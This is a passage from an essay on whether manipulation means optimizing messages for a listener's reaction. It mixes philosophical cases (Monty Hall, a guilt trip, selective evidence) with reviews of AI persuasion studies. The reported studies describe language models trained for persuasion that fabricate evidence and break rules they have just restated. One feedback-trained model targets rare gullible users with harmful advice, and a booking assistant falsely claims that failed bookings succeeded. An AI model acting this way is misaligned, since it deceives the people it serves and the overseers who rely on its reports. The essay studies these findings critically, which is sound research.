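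Repeating the comparison over many choices would help show what guides the charity's choice of letter. Suppose it runs 50 campaigns, and each time somebody also picks the draft that best explains what a donation pays for. The charity might choose the same draft once by luck. If it keeps mailing a different letter whenever the clearest one would raise less money, then clarity does not guide its choice.

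## The careful teacher and the clumsy guilt trip

A charity that wants to mail its clearest letter can identify it only by looking at how readers respond. Teachers are in the same position when they explain, for example, the Monty Hall problem, a game show puzzle that confuses many people. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides $100,000. The host then opens a different door with nothing behind it, as he always does, and offers to let the contestant switch to the other closed door. The contestant should switch, because his first pick is right only one time in three, so the other closed door hides the money two times in three.

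A teacher who has watched class after class insist that the odds are even might write 20 explanations, try each on a different group, and keep the one that helps the most students understand. She has chosen her words for the response they produce, more thoroughly than many advertisers do. If the optimization account makes her a manipulator, the account seems flawed. It also seems to miss some real manipulation, because a father can guilt-trip his daughter with the first words that enter his head.

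### Why explaining looks like manipulating

Alignment researchers have argued that designers can't simply forbid an AI to manipulate people, because manipulation is so similar to teaching. An AI with the best possible intentions may know far more than the woman it is talking to and have something important to tell her. It will simplify, leave out irrelevant details and some arguably relevant ones, stress the points that help her follow, and play down those that would only confuse her. A clever manipulator does all of this too. Honesty doesn't distinguish teaching from manipulation, because a speaker can tell someone every fact and still mislead her by the order he presents them in.

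The obvious difference is that a good explanation helps the woman understand her situation better. But designers who reward an AI for her understanding are rewarding it for producing a particular state of mind, which is what they wanted to prevent. In discussion, one participant asked whether this argument made every teacher a manipulator. The reply was that some religious groups do regard secular schooling as indoctrination, and that nobody can say where teaching ends and manipulation begins without relying on some of their own values.

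Byrnes argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that the most important job for advanced AI is to discover unfamiliar truths and explain them. Making the AI indifferent to what people believe therefore would not solve the problem for Byrnes, who wants something like a disagreeable nerd who notices where people are confused and plans how to correct them. This planning is optimization, and because people's desires depend on their beliefs, it also affects what they want.

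The argument is convincing for difficult material. Most of the Monty Hall teacher's students wouldn't understand the problem if she didn't care whether they followed, whereas anyone can report that Paris is the capital of France without watching the listener's reaction. So a rule against optimizing for any belief is too strict, though a narrower rule may still work.

### Understanding without a bottom line

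A commenter on Byrnes's post proposes that an AI should optimize for people's understanding of the evidence and arguments but not for the conclusion they draw. Suppose the AI found strong arguments that some AI system was dangerous. It would keep working on its explanation until people fully understood those arguments. If people then dismissed the arguments out of prejudice, the AI would not look for a way around the prejudice.

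This rule requires a measure of understanding other than whether people agree. The Monty Hall problem has one, because the right answer depends on how the host behaves. Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) gives two variants. If the host always opens door 2, whatever is behind it, and it happens to be empty, the remaining doors are equally likely to hide the money. If he opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the money, the contestant should not switch. Unlike a student who understands the problem, one who was merely talked into switching will switch in these games too.

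With a puzzle like this, though, anyone who follows the reasoning accepts the answer, so a teacher who aims for understanding is also aiming for a particular conclusion, whether she means to or not. The proposal is stronger where people can understand everything and still disagree, as they can about whether to give to a charity.

Understanding may also be too narrow or have effects of its own. The gambler who saw an accurate record of only the blue arm understood that arm better but chose worse, so her understanding would have to cover everything relevant to her choice. A participant in the earlier discussion also noted that, in practice, people who learn more about the world tend to become more individualist and less attached to traditional practices. A parent who values those practices could object to a lesson even if it is accurate and doesn't push a conclusion.

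### Would the speaker have argued the other side?

Another way to reply is to accept that the teacher wants her students to reach a conclusion and ask how she reached it herself. Yudkowsky's *The Bottom Line* (2007) describes an auction of two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Signs such as a blue stamp make a box more or less likely to hold the diamond. A clever arguer offers his services to both owners, and the owner of box B bids more. The arguer writes "box B contains the diamond" at the bottom of a page, then fills the space above with every sign that favors B. A curious inquirer first lists the signs of both boxes, then works out a probability from them. Different signs would have changed the inquirer's probability but not the arguer's conclusion, which depended only on who paid him.

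*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* includes an example we can use to calculate how much this matters. A coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads two-thirds of the time or one that lands heads one-third of the time. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads.

- If he had decided in advance to report those three flips, each head doubles the odds that the coin favors heads. They rise to 8 to 1, a probability of 89 percent.
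- If he names every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the probability falls to 6 percent.
- If he picks out three heads whenever there are at least three to find, the probability is only 59 percent, because either coin will usually supply them.

The clever arguer is like the man who goes looking for three heads. His claims are true, and they are even slight evidence for his side, but they will badly mislead anyone who treats them as a fair sample.

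The resulting test is whether the speaker would have worked as hard for the opposite conclusion if the evidence had favored it. If the host had followed the other rule, the teacher would have worked just as hard to convince her students to stay put. James collected the best arguments against God's existence so that his cousin would kill himself, and he would not have collected arguments for God's existence even if those had been stronger.

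A sincere believer in a conspiracy theory can also pass the test. A commenter on Byrnes's post points out that such a person feels the same from the inside as the helpful nerd does. He would gladly argue the other side if he thought the evidence supported it. The test is about whether a speaker follows the evidence as he sees it, so it can't detect whether he has misjudged it. That may be acceptable, since people usually call such a person mistaken rather than manipulative.

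A case from Gorin is more awkward for the test. A man plans to tell someone an outrageous lie in two months. To win her trust in the meantime, he gives her sensible advice and sound arguments on all sorts of subjects, but he has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. On each subject, he would have argued the other side if it had been right. But whatever the evidence showed, he would have urged her to trust him, and he never said that aloud. To apply the test, we have to know which conclusion the speaker was really after.

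### Evidence withheld, and two ways to state a risk

Even a speaker who follows the evidence can use bad means to lead a listener to the conclusion it supports. Breakey's model case of "rational manipulation" is Anna, who is strongly pro-choice and is discussing abortion with Bob. She kept true facts about fetal development from him, without his suspecting it, because she thought they would mislead him. Bob would probably have counted those facts against her position. If Anna thought the evidence favored the other side, she would presumably argue for that side and hold back whatever might mislead him there.

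Breakey's definition often allows a careful teacher to be selective. Stressing the points one finds most telling isn't manipulation, because time is limited, though that excuse is weaker in a long conversation. Nor is it manipulation if Anna omits the facts only to avoid wasting the discussion on a red herring, not to win. Listeners also expect a lawyer or a salesperson to present one side. Schoolteachers are a harder case. Some leave out true evidence precisely because children would draw the wrong conclusion from it, which strictly meets the definition. Breakey excuses them, partly because the teaching should eventually equip the children to judge such evidence for themselves.

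According to Breakey, Anna's method is wrong because it fails a "sunlight test", meaning it would stop working if Bob knew about it. Bob also ends up with a belief he can't defend, since he may drop it as soon as he learns the missing facts. The Monty Hall teacher can tell her class that she chose her explanation because it cleared up the most confusion, and it will work just as well.

A surgeon who must describe an operation by either its survival rate or its fatality rate can't stay neutral. Gorin imagines a doctor who takes advantage of this. Ms. Jackson is 90, has at most six months to live, and insists on an expensive treatment for an ailment that won't kill her. The doctor considers the treatment futile and doesn't intend to provide it, but he doesn't want to hurt her by saying so. He expects her to keep insisting if she hears that 90 percent of patients survive, so he tells her that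 10 percent die. She "refuses" the treatment and still thinks well of him.

He manipulated her by choosing one of two true sentences, and he could not have told her why he put it that way. Yet under the truth version of the optimization account this is not manipulation at all, and under the amount version it barely is, because hardly any choice is less selective than one between two options.

A surgeon who wants a patient to understand can do better within the same limits by giving both figures and checking whether her answer changes when he reverses their order. Ms. Jackson's doctor had every reason not to check this. If the patient's answer does change, she isn't yet deciding based on the risk, and the surgeon needs to explain more.

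### Facts chosen for their value to the listener

Another suggestion is for an AI to estimate what a person believes and wants, then tell her the facts most useful for her decisions, rather than aim at a state of mind. Decision theorists call this usefulness the value of information, which is how much better she can expect to do if she learns a fact before she chooses. It differs from person to person. Someone who loves chocolate gains more from learning that a cake contains it than someone who is indifferent to it.

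The gambler is a good test case if she pulls only once. Her estimates are still 1 for the red arm and 2 for the blue, each with a variance of 1. If she first learned blue's true average, B, she would switch to red whenever B was below 1. By her own beliefs, learning B is worth E[max(1, B)] − 2, or about 0.08. Learning red's average is worth the same, and learning both is worth about 0.20. An adviser who follows the rule will therefore show her both records if he can. She then stays on blue, the better arm, and he has no chance to mislead her by showing only one record.

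The rule is less helpful if the adviser can show her only one record. By her beliefs the two are equally valuable, but the blue record will make her switch and leave her worse off by 1/6, while the red record won't leave her worse off. The value of information, calculated from her own beliefs, can never be negative, because she can't foresee, as the adviser can, that a true fact will lead her to a worse choice.

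He might then use his own knowledge to calculate how each report would actually change her winnings. The blue record would change them by −1/6, while the red record, or both together, would change them by zero. By this measure he has no reason to tell her anything, even if she would like to know the truth, because she is already playing the correct arm. He is also choosing his words by the reaction he predicts again, which the suggestion was supposed to avoid.

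A true fact that only makes someone sad has no value for her decisions, but a person who blurts it out is usually tactless rather than manipulative. Choosing facts by their value for the listener's decisions seems a fair rule for being helpful, but as a definition of manipulation it covers the wrong things. It also gives no guidance when a message changes what the listener wants, because the calculation takes her wants as given.

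### What she would conclude on reflection

If the speaker has to take a predicted reaction into account, perhaps it should be the one the listener would have after ideal reflection. This standard handles some cases well. Given what Ms. Jackson values, she would have kept demanding the treatment after any amount of thought, so the doctor moved her away from her own considered view. Gorin contrasts her with a severely depressed patient who can't bring herself to make the decision she would otherwise judge best, until her doctor words the options in a way that lets her make it. By the same standard, this second doctor gives good counsel. Gorin says that the second doctor also manipulates her patient, but does nothing wrong.

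Gorin's description seems closer to ordinary usage, because both doctors rely on the same quirk of the mind. A test based on reflection separates the harmful use from the helpful one by judging their results. By that test, Anna did not manipulate Bob, as long as she is right about abortion and he would eventually have agreed with her. The test then leaves out Breakey's complaint that she made up Bob's mind for him.

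Byrnes raises doubts about the standard because it is unclear whether reflection has a definite result, what to do if a person with unlimited time to reflect would go mad, and how many people would reach true beliefs. An AI that acted on its forecast of what someone would conclude on reflection might also refuse her current instructions. Asking her afterward whether she approves is no substitute, since successful brainwashing leaves people glad that it happened.

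A commenter on Byrnes's post outlines a proposal for getting around that last problem and attributes it to the research group ARC Theory. The proposal is to consult several possible future versions of the person. Suppose an AI could send a woman any of several messages. Each would lead to a different later version of her, and each version could ask honest questions about how the others turned out. The AI sends a message only if these versions, taken together, approve of it. An irresistible advertisement for paperclips would win over the version who saw it, but the rest would see her world full of paperclips and object. The commenter admits that the outcome can depend heavily on how much weight each version gets. Somebody has to set those weights, and that choice could decide the close cases.

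### Tactics that nobody searched for

Other cases are a problem for this definition because they involve so little choice among possible messages. The teenager who nags for a phone just repeats himself. Mike may never have considered anything but a guilt trip to keep his daughter Janice from going to New York, and a language model may copy a guilt trip from the novels it was trained on.

A defender of the optimization account can reply that Mike's words had been optimized before he used them. Small children learn that whining works and keep doing it, and families pass down the phrases that get results. On this view, Mike didn't need 100 drafts because generations of parents had already tested phrases like his.

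This is plausible when the history is short and somebody knows it. Suppose a new clerk at the charity copies last year's letter, including its made-up deadline, without wondering why the deadline is there. The charity selected that letter because it brought in the most money, though the clerk had no part in the selection. For Mike, the history is mostly guesswork. Some manipulation also has no history of success. A teenager is still nagging even if their parents have never given in, and a spiteful person can take just a few seconds to invent a new way to make someone feel guilty.

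The reply also proves too much, because ordinary speech has been selected in the same way. People say "please" partly because it gets them help. The teacher borrows examples that colleagues found effective. Breakey discusses William Schrier's 1930 defense of rhetoric, in which Schrier observed that people accept many kinds of non-rational influence. Breakey's own list includes catchy jingles, perfume and eye-catching roadside signs. People have refined all of these by noticing what others respond to. If inherited selection counts in full, "please" may be among the most manipulative words in English, since so many speakers have tested it. Manipulation can be defined broadly, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but the broader the definition, the less reason there is to presume that manipulation is wrong.

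It works better to ignore how the message was developed and ask how the speaker's words depend on the listener now. This test applies even when the speaker didn't have to compare drafts, as with the teenager and Mike. The teenager asks for a phone on the twelfth evening because his parents refused on the eleventh, and he would stop as soon as they agreed. If Mike told Janice about his fear because he was frightened and wanted her to know, and would have said it once whatever she did, he was confiding in her. He was manipulating her if he kept it up all weekend because she was weakening.

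A language model that only continues text in the usual way also passes this test, because its reply doesn't depend on how this reader will react. That changes if a company notices that such replies keep people talking and chooses the model for that reason. The company has then selected the model for its effect on people, recently enough for somebody to check.

### What remains of the four versions

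The amount version fails as a definition. It rates the teacher, with her 20 explanations, as far more manipulative than Ms. Jackson's doctor, who had two sentences to choose from, or Mike, who may have had one. Inheritance doesn't fix this, for the reasons just given. Optimization pressure can still indicate how hard a sender pursued an aim, once something else has shown that the aim was bad. The truth version fails too, because Anna and the doctor said nothing false. It is still useful as a minimum requirement, since it would have kept the made-up deadline out of the charity's letter.

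The target version and the counterfactual version can work if they are combined. The target version has to allow optimizing for understanding while ruling out optimizing for agreement. Since one message often produces both, it needs a way to tell which of them the speaker was after. The counterfactual version tests whether the message depended on the expected reaction, but the teacher's message depends on that too. It has to test what the speaker would do if the listener understood everything and still disagreed.

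| Speaker | Would argue the other side if the evidence favored it | Message would still work if the speaker explained the choice | Would let the matter rest if the listener understood and disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monty Hall teacher | Yes | Yes | Yes, though it would rarely happen |
| Anna | Yes | No | No |
| Ms. Jackson's doctor | Probably | No | No |
| Nagging teenager | No | Yes | No |
| Mike, keeping it up all weekend | Probably | Yes | No |

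Only the last column separates the teacher from everyone else, and it isn't perfect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions someone who keeps offering rational arguments to a person who has made it clear that she doesn't want them. He won't let the matter rest and he goes too far, but he doesn't seem to be manipulating her. To avoid counting him as a manipulator, a defender could add that a further message is innocent if it offers a new reason and leaves the listener free to reject it.

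With these repairs, the account needs a theory of good reasoning after all, because it has to define understanding and what counts as a reason. That brings it close to Klenk's view. It keeps its practical advantage where the sender uses an explicit scoring rule, because the rule determines whether the sender chooses the draft that readers understand best or the one that best persuades them.

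## What happens to messages when persuasion is optimized harder

A charity that scores its letters only by the money they raise may still mail an honest one, depending on the drafts and the readers. Suppose 5 percent of drafts contain a made-up deadline, and letters with a deadline always raise more than letters without one. The chance that the highest-earning of n drafts contains a deadline is then 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or about 10 percent for two drafts, 46 percent for 12 and 99 percent for 100. If readers distrust deadlines, so that these letters always raise less, the charity mails one only when every draft contains a deadline, which happens 1 time in 400 with two drafts.

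Harder selection makes a dishonest tactic more common if it works and rarer if it doesn't. Experiments can test whether optimizing for a response causes the lies, pressure or faulty reasoning that count as manipulation on other accounts, and whether heavy optimization is at least a warning sign of them. No experiment can show that manipulation is optimization, because that is a question about how to use the word. But the definition is less appealing if the messages it counts as most manipulative are ones that nobody has reason to complain about.

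### A prosecutor rewarded for convictions

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained language models to act as prosecutors in a game based on trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each game has a fixed list of evidence, which only the prosecutor can see. The prosecutor argues for conviction over three rounds, and after each round a juror, also a language model, states the probability that the defendant is guilty. A neutral juror starts at 50 percent, while a stubborn one starts at 10 percent and is told to discount weak arguments.

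Because the list is fixed, any witness or document not on it is invented, which makes lies easier to find than in an open debate. The researchers had a language model check the transcripts for fabricated claims and for 11 tactics they classed as misaligned, such as distorting the evidence, making threats and misstating the burden of proof. People reviewed the model's judgments on 30 transcripts and agreed with 95 percent of them.

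The prosecutors were two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The researchers trained them with 100 steps of reinforcement learning on 1,121 trials and kept another 100 for testing. The reward was the juror's final belief in guilt minus its starting belief, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. The prosecutor's prompt included an instruction to be honest about what it presented, but the reward didn't depend on honesty.

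With the stubborn juror, training increased the average shift in belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. This juror started at 0.10, so it ended up about 96 percent sure of guilt on average with either trained model. With an average that high, it can have finished at 50 percent or below in at most 8 out of 100 trials. The evidence was presumably weak in more trials than that, so the juror must have ended up favoring guilt in some of those.

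Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. In one case against two men accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes, the trained prosecutor told the juror about a handwritten note and "a public-house surveillance video". Neither was on the list, and no court before 1914 could have seen a surveillance video. The prosecutor also said the evidence raised the probability of guilt to over 90 percent.

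The number of different misaligned tactics per game rose by more than 25 percent. After training against the neutral juror, the smaller model fabricated something in 73 percent of games, but against the stubborn juror it did so in nearly all of them. The models also fabricated more in two games they hadn't trained on, one about selling a house and one about giving nutrition advice.

Wei and colleagues analyzed 8,800 transcripts in which the models had different instructions about tactics, and adjusted for differences between cases and prompts. Distorting evidence, inventing it and telling the juror what to believe were among the tactics most strongly associated with large shifts in the juror's belief. Several acceptable tactics, including logical appeals, were also associated with larger shifts. These correlations don't establish how much each tactic moved the juror, but they suggest that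 honest arguments were rewarded too, and that training reinforced whichever effective tactics the models found first.

### A juror with no reason for doubt

The juror was told that the prosecutor might reveal only part of the evidence, but that all of it would be true. The juror therefore had no reason to question a surveillance video, and there was no defense lawyer to object. The game shows that optimization can find lies and make them more frequent where they work, but it is weak evidence of how often they would work on people. Replacing the juror with a different language model gave similar results, so the effect wasn't a quirk of one model, but the game still differs greatly from a courtroom.

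The classification of tactics is also open to dispute. The researchers list 42, and the 31 they call acceptable include appeals to guilt and fear, time pressure, and compliments meant to increase the speaker's influence. Noggle would call some of these manipulative, depending on how much guilt or fear the speaker thought the situation deserved. On the other hand, a prosecutor who announces that guilt is 90 percent likely is being blunt, but not obviously manipulative. For Klenk, even logical appeals would be manipulative if the model made them only because they led to convictions. The count of misaligned tactics therefore doesn't match any of the philosophical accounts, and the count of fabricated claims is easier to interpret.

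Some of the fabrications may not have been lies. Wei and colleagues showed models claims that the models had invented and asked whether each was a true fact about the case. Models accepted more of the same inventions as true as training progressed. They made more of these errors when asked in the middle of a trial, while playing the prosecutor, than when asked separately. So a model may have fabricated evidence partly because it had become worse at telling what was on the list.

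This matters to philosophers who think manipulation requires an intention to mislead. It doesn't affect the optimization account or Klenk's, because training favored the inventions for their effect on the juror, whether or not the model could recognize them as inventions.

### Changing what the score rewards

The researchers then tried to stop the fabrications while keeping the models persuasive. Before any training, adding a list of permitted and forbidden tactics to the prompt reduced misaligned tactics per game by 6 percent in the smaller model and 14 percent in the larger one. Giving the models both the list and 614 clean transcripts to imitate reduced these tactics by 16 to 45 percent, depending on the model and on who had written the transcripts. But once the models began training for belief shift, they quickly went back to the forbidden tactics. In their written reasoning, they sometimes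 restated the rules correctly just before breaking them.

Teaching the models to recognize fabricated evidence didn't help much either. They became almost perfect at spotting it in tests but still used about as many misaligned tactics as models without this training.

Changing the reward worked better. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 for each misaligned tactic the checker found in a game, a heavy penalty given that a stubborn juror's belief can shift by at most 0.9. The table shows the changes after 200 steps of training. All the models had the list of rules in their prompts, and some had also imitated clean transcripts written by GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model.

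| Prosecutor trained with the penalty | Misaligned tactics per game | Shift in the juror's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, rules only | −57% | +27% |
| Larger model, rules only | −55% | +26% |
| Smaller model, rules and clean transcripts | −72% | +31% |
| Larger model, rules and clean transcripts | −61% | +49% |

These prosecutors still became more persuasive, but by much less than in the original runs, where the shift grew by 76 percent for the smaller model and 132 percent for the larger one. The penalty removed threats and other coercive tactics more easily than false or distorted evidence. The model that imposed the penalties also counted the misaligned tactics afterward, so the prosecutors may partly have learned to phrase things in ways it missed. The human review included transcripts from penalized models, which makes this less likely, but it covered only 30 transcripts in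 all.

The comparison between the two rewards is the most useful of these results for judging the optimization account. In the same game, the same models fabricated more when trained only for belief shift and used fewer misaligned tactics when trained with the penalty. This is good evidence that the original reward, rather than training itself, caused the fabrications.

The comparison between the two prosecutors is bad for the amount version of the account, under which a message is more manipulative the harder someone optimized it. The penalized models trained for twice as many steps. Training steps are a cruder measure of optimization pressure than KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Still, it would be strange to call the penalized prosecutor more manipulative than the one with the surveillance video because it had trained for longer.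 The target version handles the comparison better, since the two prosecutors had different targets. Klenk might well say that both are manipulative, because the penalized one stops using false evidence to avoid losing points, not to help the juror see what reasons there are.

### The best of 12 replies, sent to real people

The nearest equivalent with human listeners is an earlier and much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with language models set up to change their minds. Some of the chatbots used best-of-n selection, as the charity does with its letters. The researchers trained a scoring model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent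 the one with the highest score.

For open models, which anyone can download, this selection made conversations 2.3 percentage points more persuasive and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Participants were randomly assigned to get the selected replies or not, so the selection caused both changes. But the drop in accuracy was small, so learning that a program had picked each reply from 12 would give someone only slightly more reason to doubt any particular claim.

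Selection added even less for the leading commercial models, about 0.6 points of persuasion on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models may write more consistent replies, which would leave the scoring model less to choose from. Selecting from 12 nearly identical replies barely changes the message, so the number of drafts can overstate how much optimization took place.

The researchers also trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, which is another way of optimizing for a response. This training increased the share of accurate claims by 4.9 points but didn't make the models noticeably more persuasive. Someone who thinks optimization corrupts messages could therefore argue that this attempt at optimization failed.

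It isn't clear that the false claims made the conversations more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, the share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points, but persuasiveness did not increase. The number of checkable claims was a better predictor, with each additional claim associated with an extra 0.3 points of opinion change across rhetorical strategies. A model pushed to produce more claims may run out of true ones. In the trial game, fabrications were associated with larger shifts in belief, but the juror had instructions to trust them.

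When a model makes more claims to persuade people, it can also make many more false ones. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions in their experiments would move opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. It would also make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30 percent of them inaccurate, whereas the average conversation had fewer than 6, 16 percent of them inaccurate. That works out to between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one, even though the share of inaccurate claims does not quite double.

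Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Presenting many claims quickly is hard to classify as either. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, which is too short to inspect 22 claims, even if all of them are true. If people were responding to the apparent amount of evidence, their reasoning may have suffered even if nobody lied. But the experiments measured people's opinions, and careful thought could have changed those opinions in the same way.

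### Small gains and rare falsehoods

Advertisers, candidates and people who post on social media also compete for an audience's approval. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, one Qwen and one Llama, to win such contests. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and posts about real news stories. Twenty simulated readers compared two versions of each message, and each picked the one they preferred. The models then learned to write more like the winner. In one form of training, they also learned to predict what the readers had thought of each version.

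Another model checked the results against the original product descriptions, biographies and articles. One pitch said that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. A post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80, while the article reported at least 78.

The paper's abstract pairs some gains in popularity from one model with increases in falsehood from another. The table therefore compares each trained model with its untrained version, using the form of training that included readers' thoughts. A win rate of 50 percent would mean no improvement.

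| Model and task | Win rate after training | Messages with false claims before | Messages with false claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six rows, and the rate nearly tripled for Qwen on social media. But the checker found no falsehoods in most messages, and some of the changes are tiny. In a test set of 1,024, only about 4 more of Qwen's sales pitches contained false claims, and its pitches were hardly any more popular than before.

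Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. Results also changed with the audience. When El and Zou gave the simulated readers demographic profiles instead of biographies, misleading sales pitches and populist campaign language still increased on average. False claims in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behavior on social media fell slightly. This is roughly what we would expect from the arithmetic about deadlines, because the same amount of selection can favor different messages when readers want different things.

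The researchers checked one of the results with human raters, who compared product descriptions by the trained and untrained Llama models and said which would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 percent, almost exactly the same rate as the simulated customers. So training on simulated customers produced pitches that people preferred, but the test doesn't show that the false claims were the reason. Fewer than 3 percent of the pitches contained them.

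These results support the claim that optimizing for approval often makes a model's messages somewhat less truthful, even when it is instructed to be truthful, though there are exceptions. The results give much less support to using optimization as a warning sign for a single message. For example, a shopper who knew that Llama's pitch came from the trained model would still be right to expect an accurate one.

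### Bad advice for the few who reward it

An average across users can hide deception if a model deceives only some of them. In an older experiment, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). The main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, showed almost no bad behavior at the start. In one setting, users talked to it about their problems as they might to a therapist, and some wanted encouragement to do things like take drugs or steal.

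When every simulated user rated such encouragement highly, the model learned to provide it within a few rounds of training. The researchers then changed the users so that only 2 percent rewarded harmful advice. The model learned to identify those users and encourage them, while it still gave the others proper advice.

Williams and colleagues tested the trained model on two users who differed only in character traits suggesting that one was gullible and the other independent, and the model gave them different advice. The model also targeted susceptible users when their descriptions didn't say they were gullible, as long as something else told the two groups apart.

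This is close to the stricter form of the counterfactual test, which keeps the sender's objective the same and changes only the reaction the sender can expect. The model clearly fails this test, because what it said to a user depended on what that kind of user would reward.

But by the same test, the model's good advice to the other 98 percent was manipulative too, because the model gave it as a result of users like them rewarding it in training. Klenk's account has the same consequence if the ratings alone explain what the model said. With a theory based on the listener's reasoning or interests, we can say what most people would want to say, that the model manipulated the susceptible users and gave everyone else good advice. The optimization account can explain why nobody should trust the system, since it would give bad advice to anyone who started rewarding bad advice, but that seems to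 be a fact about the system more than about each message.

The experiment also included a booking assistant whose booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see the error, and the model learned to tell them it had made the booking. To stop this, the researchers used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. The lies stopped, but the assistant began talking users out of their plans, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. That question contains no false statement, so under the truth version of the optimization account, the filter had solved the problem, even though the model's replies were still optimized to avoid a bad rating and the user still had no ticket.

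The experiment shows that a model can find users who reward harmful advice, even when such users are rare. It can't show how many real users would reward it, because no real person gave any of these ratings and the researchers decided in advance that some users would.

This kind of targeting differs from tailoring political arguments to each listener, which seems to add little. Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalization made conversations only about 0.4 points more persuasive, and Argyle and colleagues (2025) found no evidence that customized messages changed attitudes much more than a single generic one. The therapy model only had to learn which users would welcome bad advice, without finding better arguments for them.

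### When the facts do the persuading

Other experiments show AI systems changing people's minds without such drawbacks. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a language model that argued against it, and their belief in it fell. Costello and colleagues say this line of research suggests that models persuade because they can produce a lot of relevant evidence and explain it well. Checks of such conversations found few false claims.

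The model's messages were aimed at producing a particular belief, and it could adapt its evidence to whatever the person said. Yet few people would object to a conversation in which a believer hears accurate facts about a theory and changes her mind. The case therefore raises the same problem for the optimization account as the Monty Hall teacher. On Tarsney's account, the model didn't manipulate the believers if they would have changed their views in the same way with all the evidence and enough time to think.

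In later experiments with nearly 4,000 Americans, Costello and colleagues had the model argue either for or against a conspiracy theory to test whether this kind of persuasion works better when it supports the truth. When the model was allowed to lie, it could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and arguing for the truth had no consistent advantage. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and collaborative than people who heard the case against it, and they reported more trust in AI.

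Some differences favored the truth. Arguments against the conspiracy theories produced more of the very large changes in belief, and a later correction could undo the effect of arguments for them. The rule allowing only accurate arguments also favored the truth, and one newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories.

Whether the model argued for or against the conspiracy, it had the same general instruction to persuade and the same kind of listener, so there is no reason to think it optimized harder when arguing for it. If one conversation was worse than the other, the amount of optimization doesn't explain why. The conversations differed in whether the conclusion was true and whether the model could lie to support it. This fits the trial game, where a penalty for misaligned tactics made more difference than the length of training.

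The experiments don't show what would happen if someone trained a debunking model for many steps purely on how far belief fell. Such a model would start with plenty of true things to say, but the prosecutors also had real evidence, often a good deal of it, and still learned to invent more.

### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

Studies like these measure what happens when people agree to talk with a persuasive chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to everyday use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used the same chatbot without this instruction. The third also used the chatbot without the instruction, then had a single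 conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. A standard deviation is the typical spread in people's attitudes, so even the larger effect was only about a third of that spread.

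The comparison doesn't prove that hiding an argument weakens it. The hidden chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up, so someone who seldom talked about economic policy would have heard few of its arguments, while the open conversation stayed on the subject throughout. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot outside an experiment can't force anyone to sit through an openly persuasive conversation.

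Similarly, *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models changed people's opinions when instructed to argue for a side, but that their ordinary informative answers had no detectable effect. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that despite strong results in studies, there is no evidence yet of AI persuasion on that scale outside them. That could change if people start choosing to have long political conversations with chatbots.

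None of this shows that harder optimization is harmless. Velez and colleagues compared a hidden aim with an open one, not a chatbot that searched hard for the right words with one that didn't. A chatbot trained for weeks on which hidden remarks changed people's minds might have an effect larger than 1 point, though the subject would still need to come up.

The result does separate manipulating people from changing their opinions. By Susser and colleagues' definition, which requires covert influence that exploits weaknesses in how people decide, the hidden chatbot comes much closer to manipulation than the open conversation does. Its users also didn't know about the target it was working toward, and they would have seen its arguments quite differently if they had. Someone who looked for manipulation by measuring changes in opinion would have picked out the open conversation and missed the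 hidden chatbot.

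## Measuring optimization when the process is known

Anyone who could read the hidden chatbot's instructions would have known what it was aiming at, even if it had changed nobody's opinion. Suppose an auditor has the same kind of access to the charity and can see its 100 drafts, the donations it predicted for each, and the rule it used to choose one. She can then try to calculate how strongly the charity optimized its letter. Two common measures both express this in bits.

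### Results at least as good

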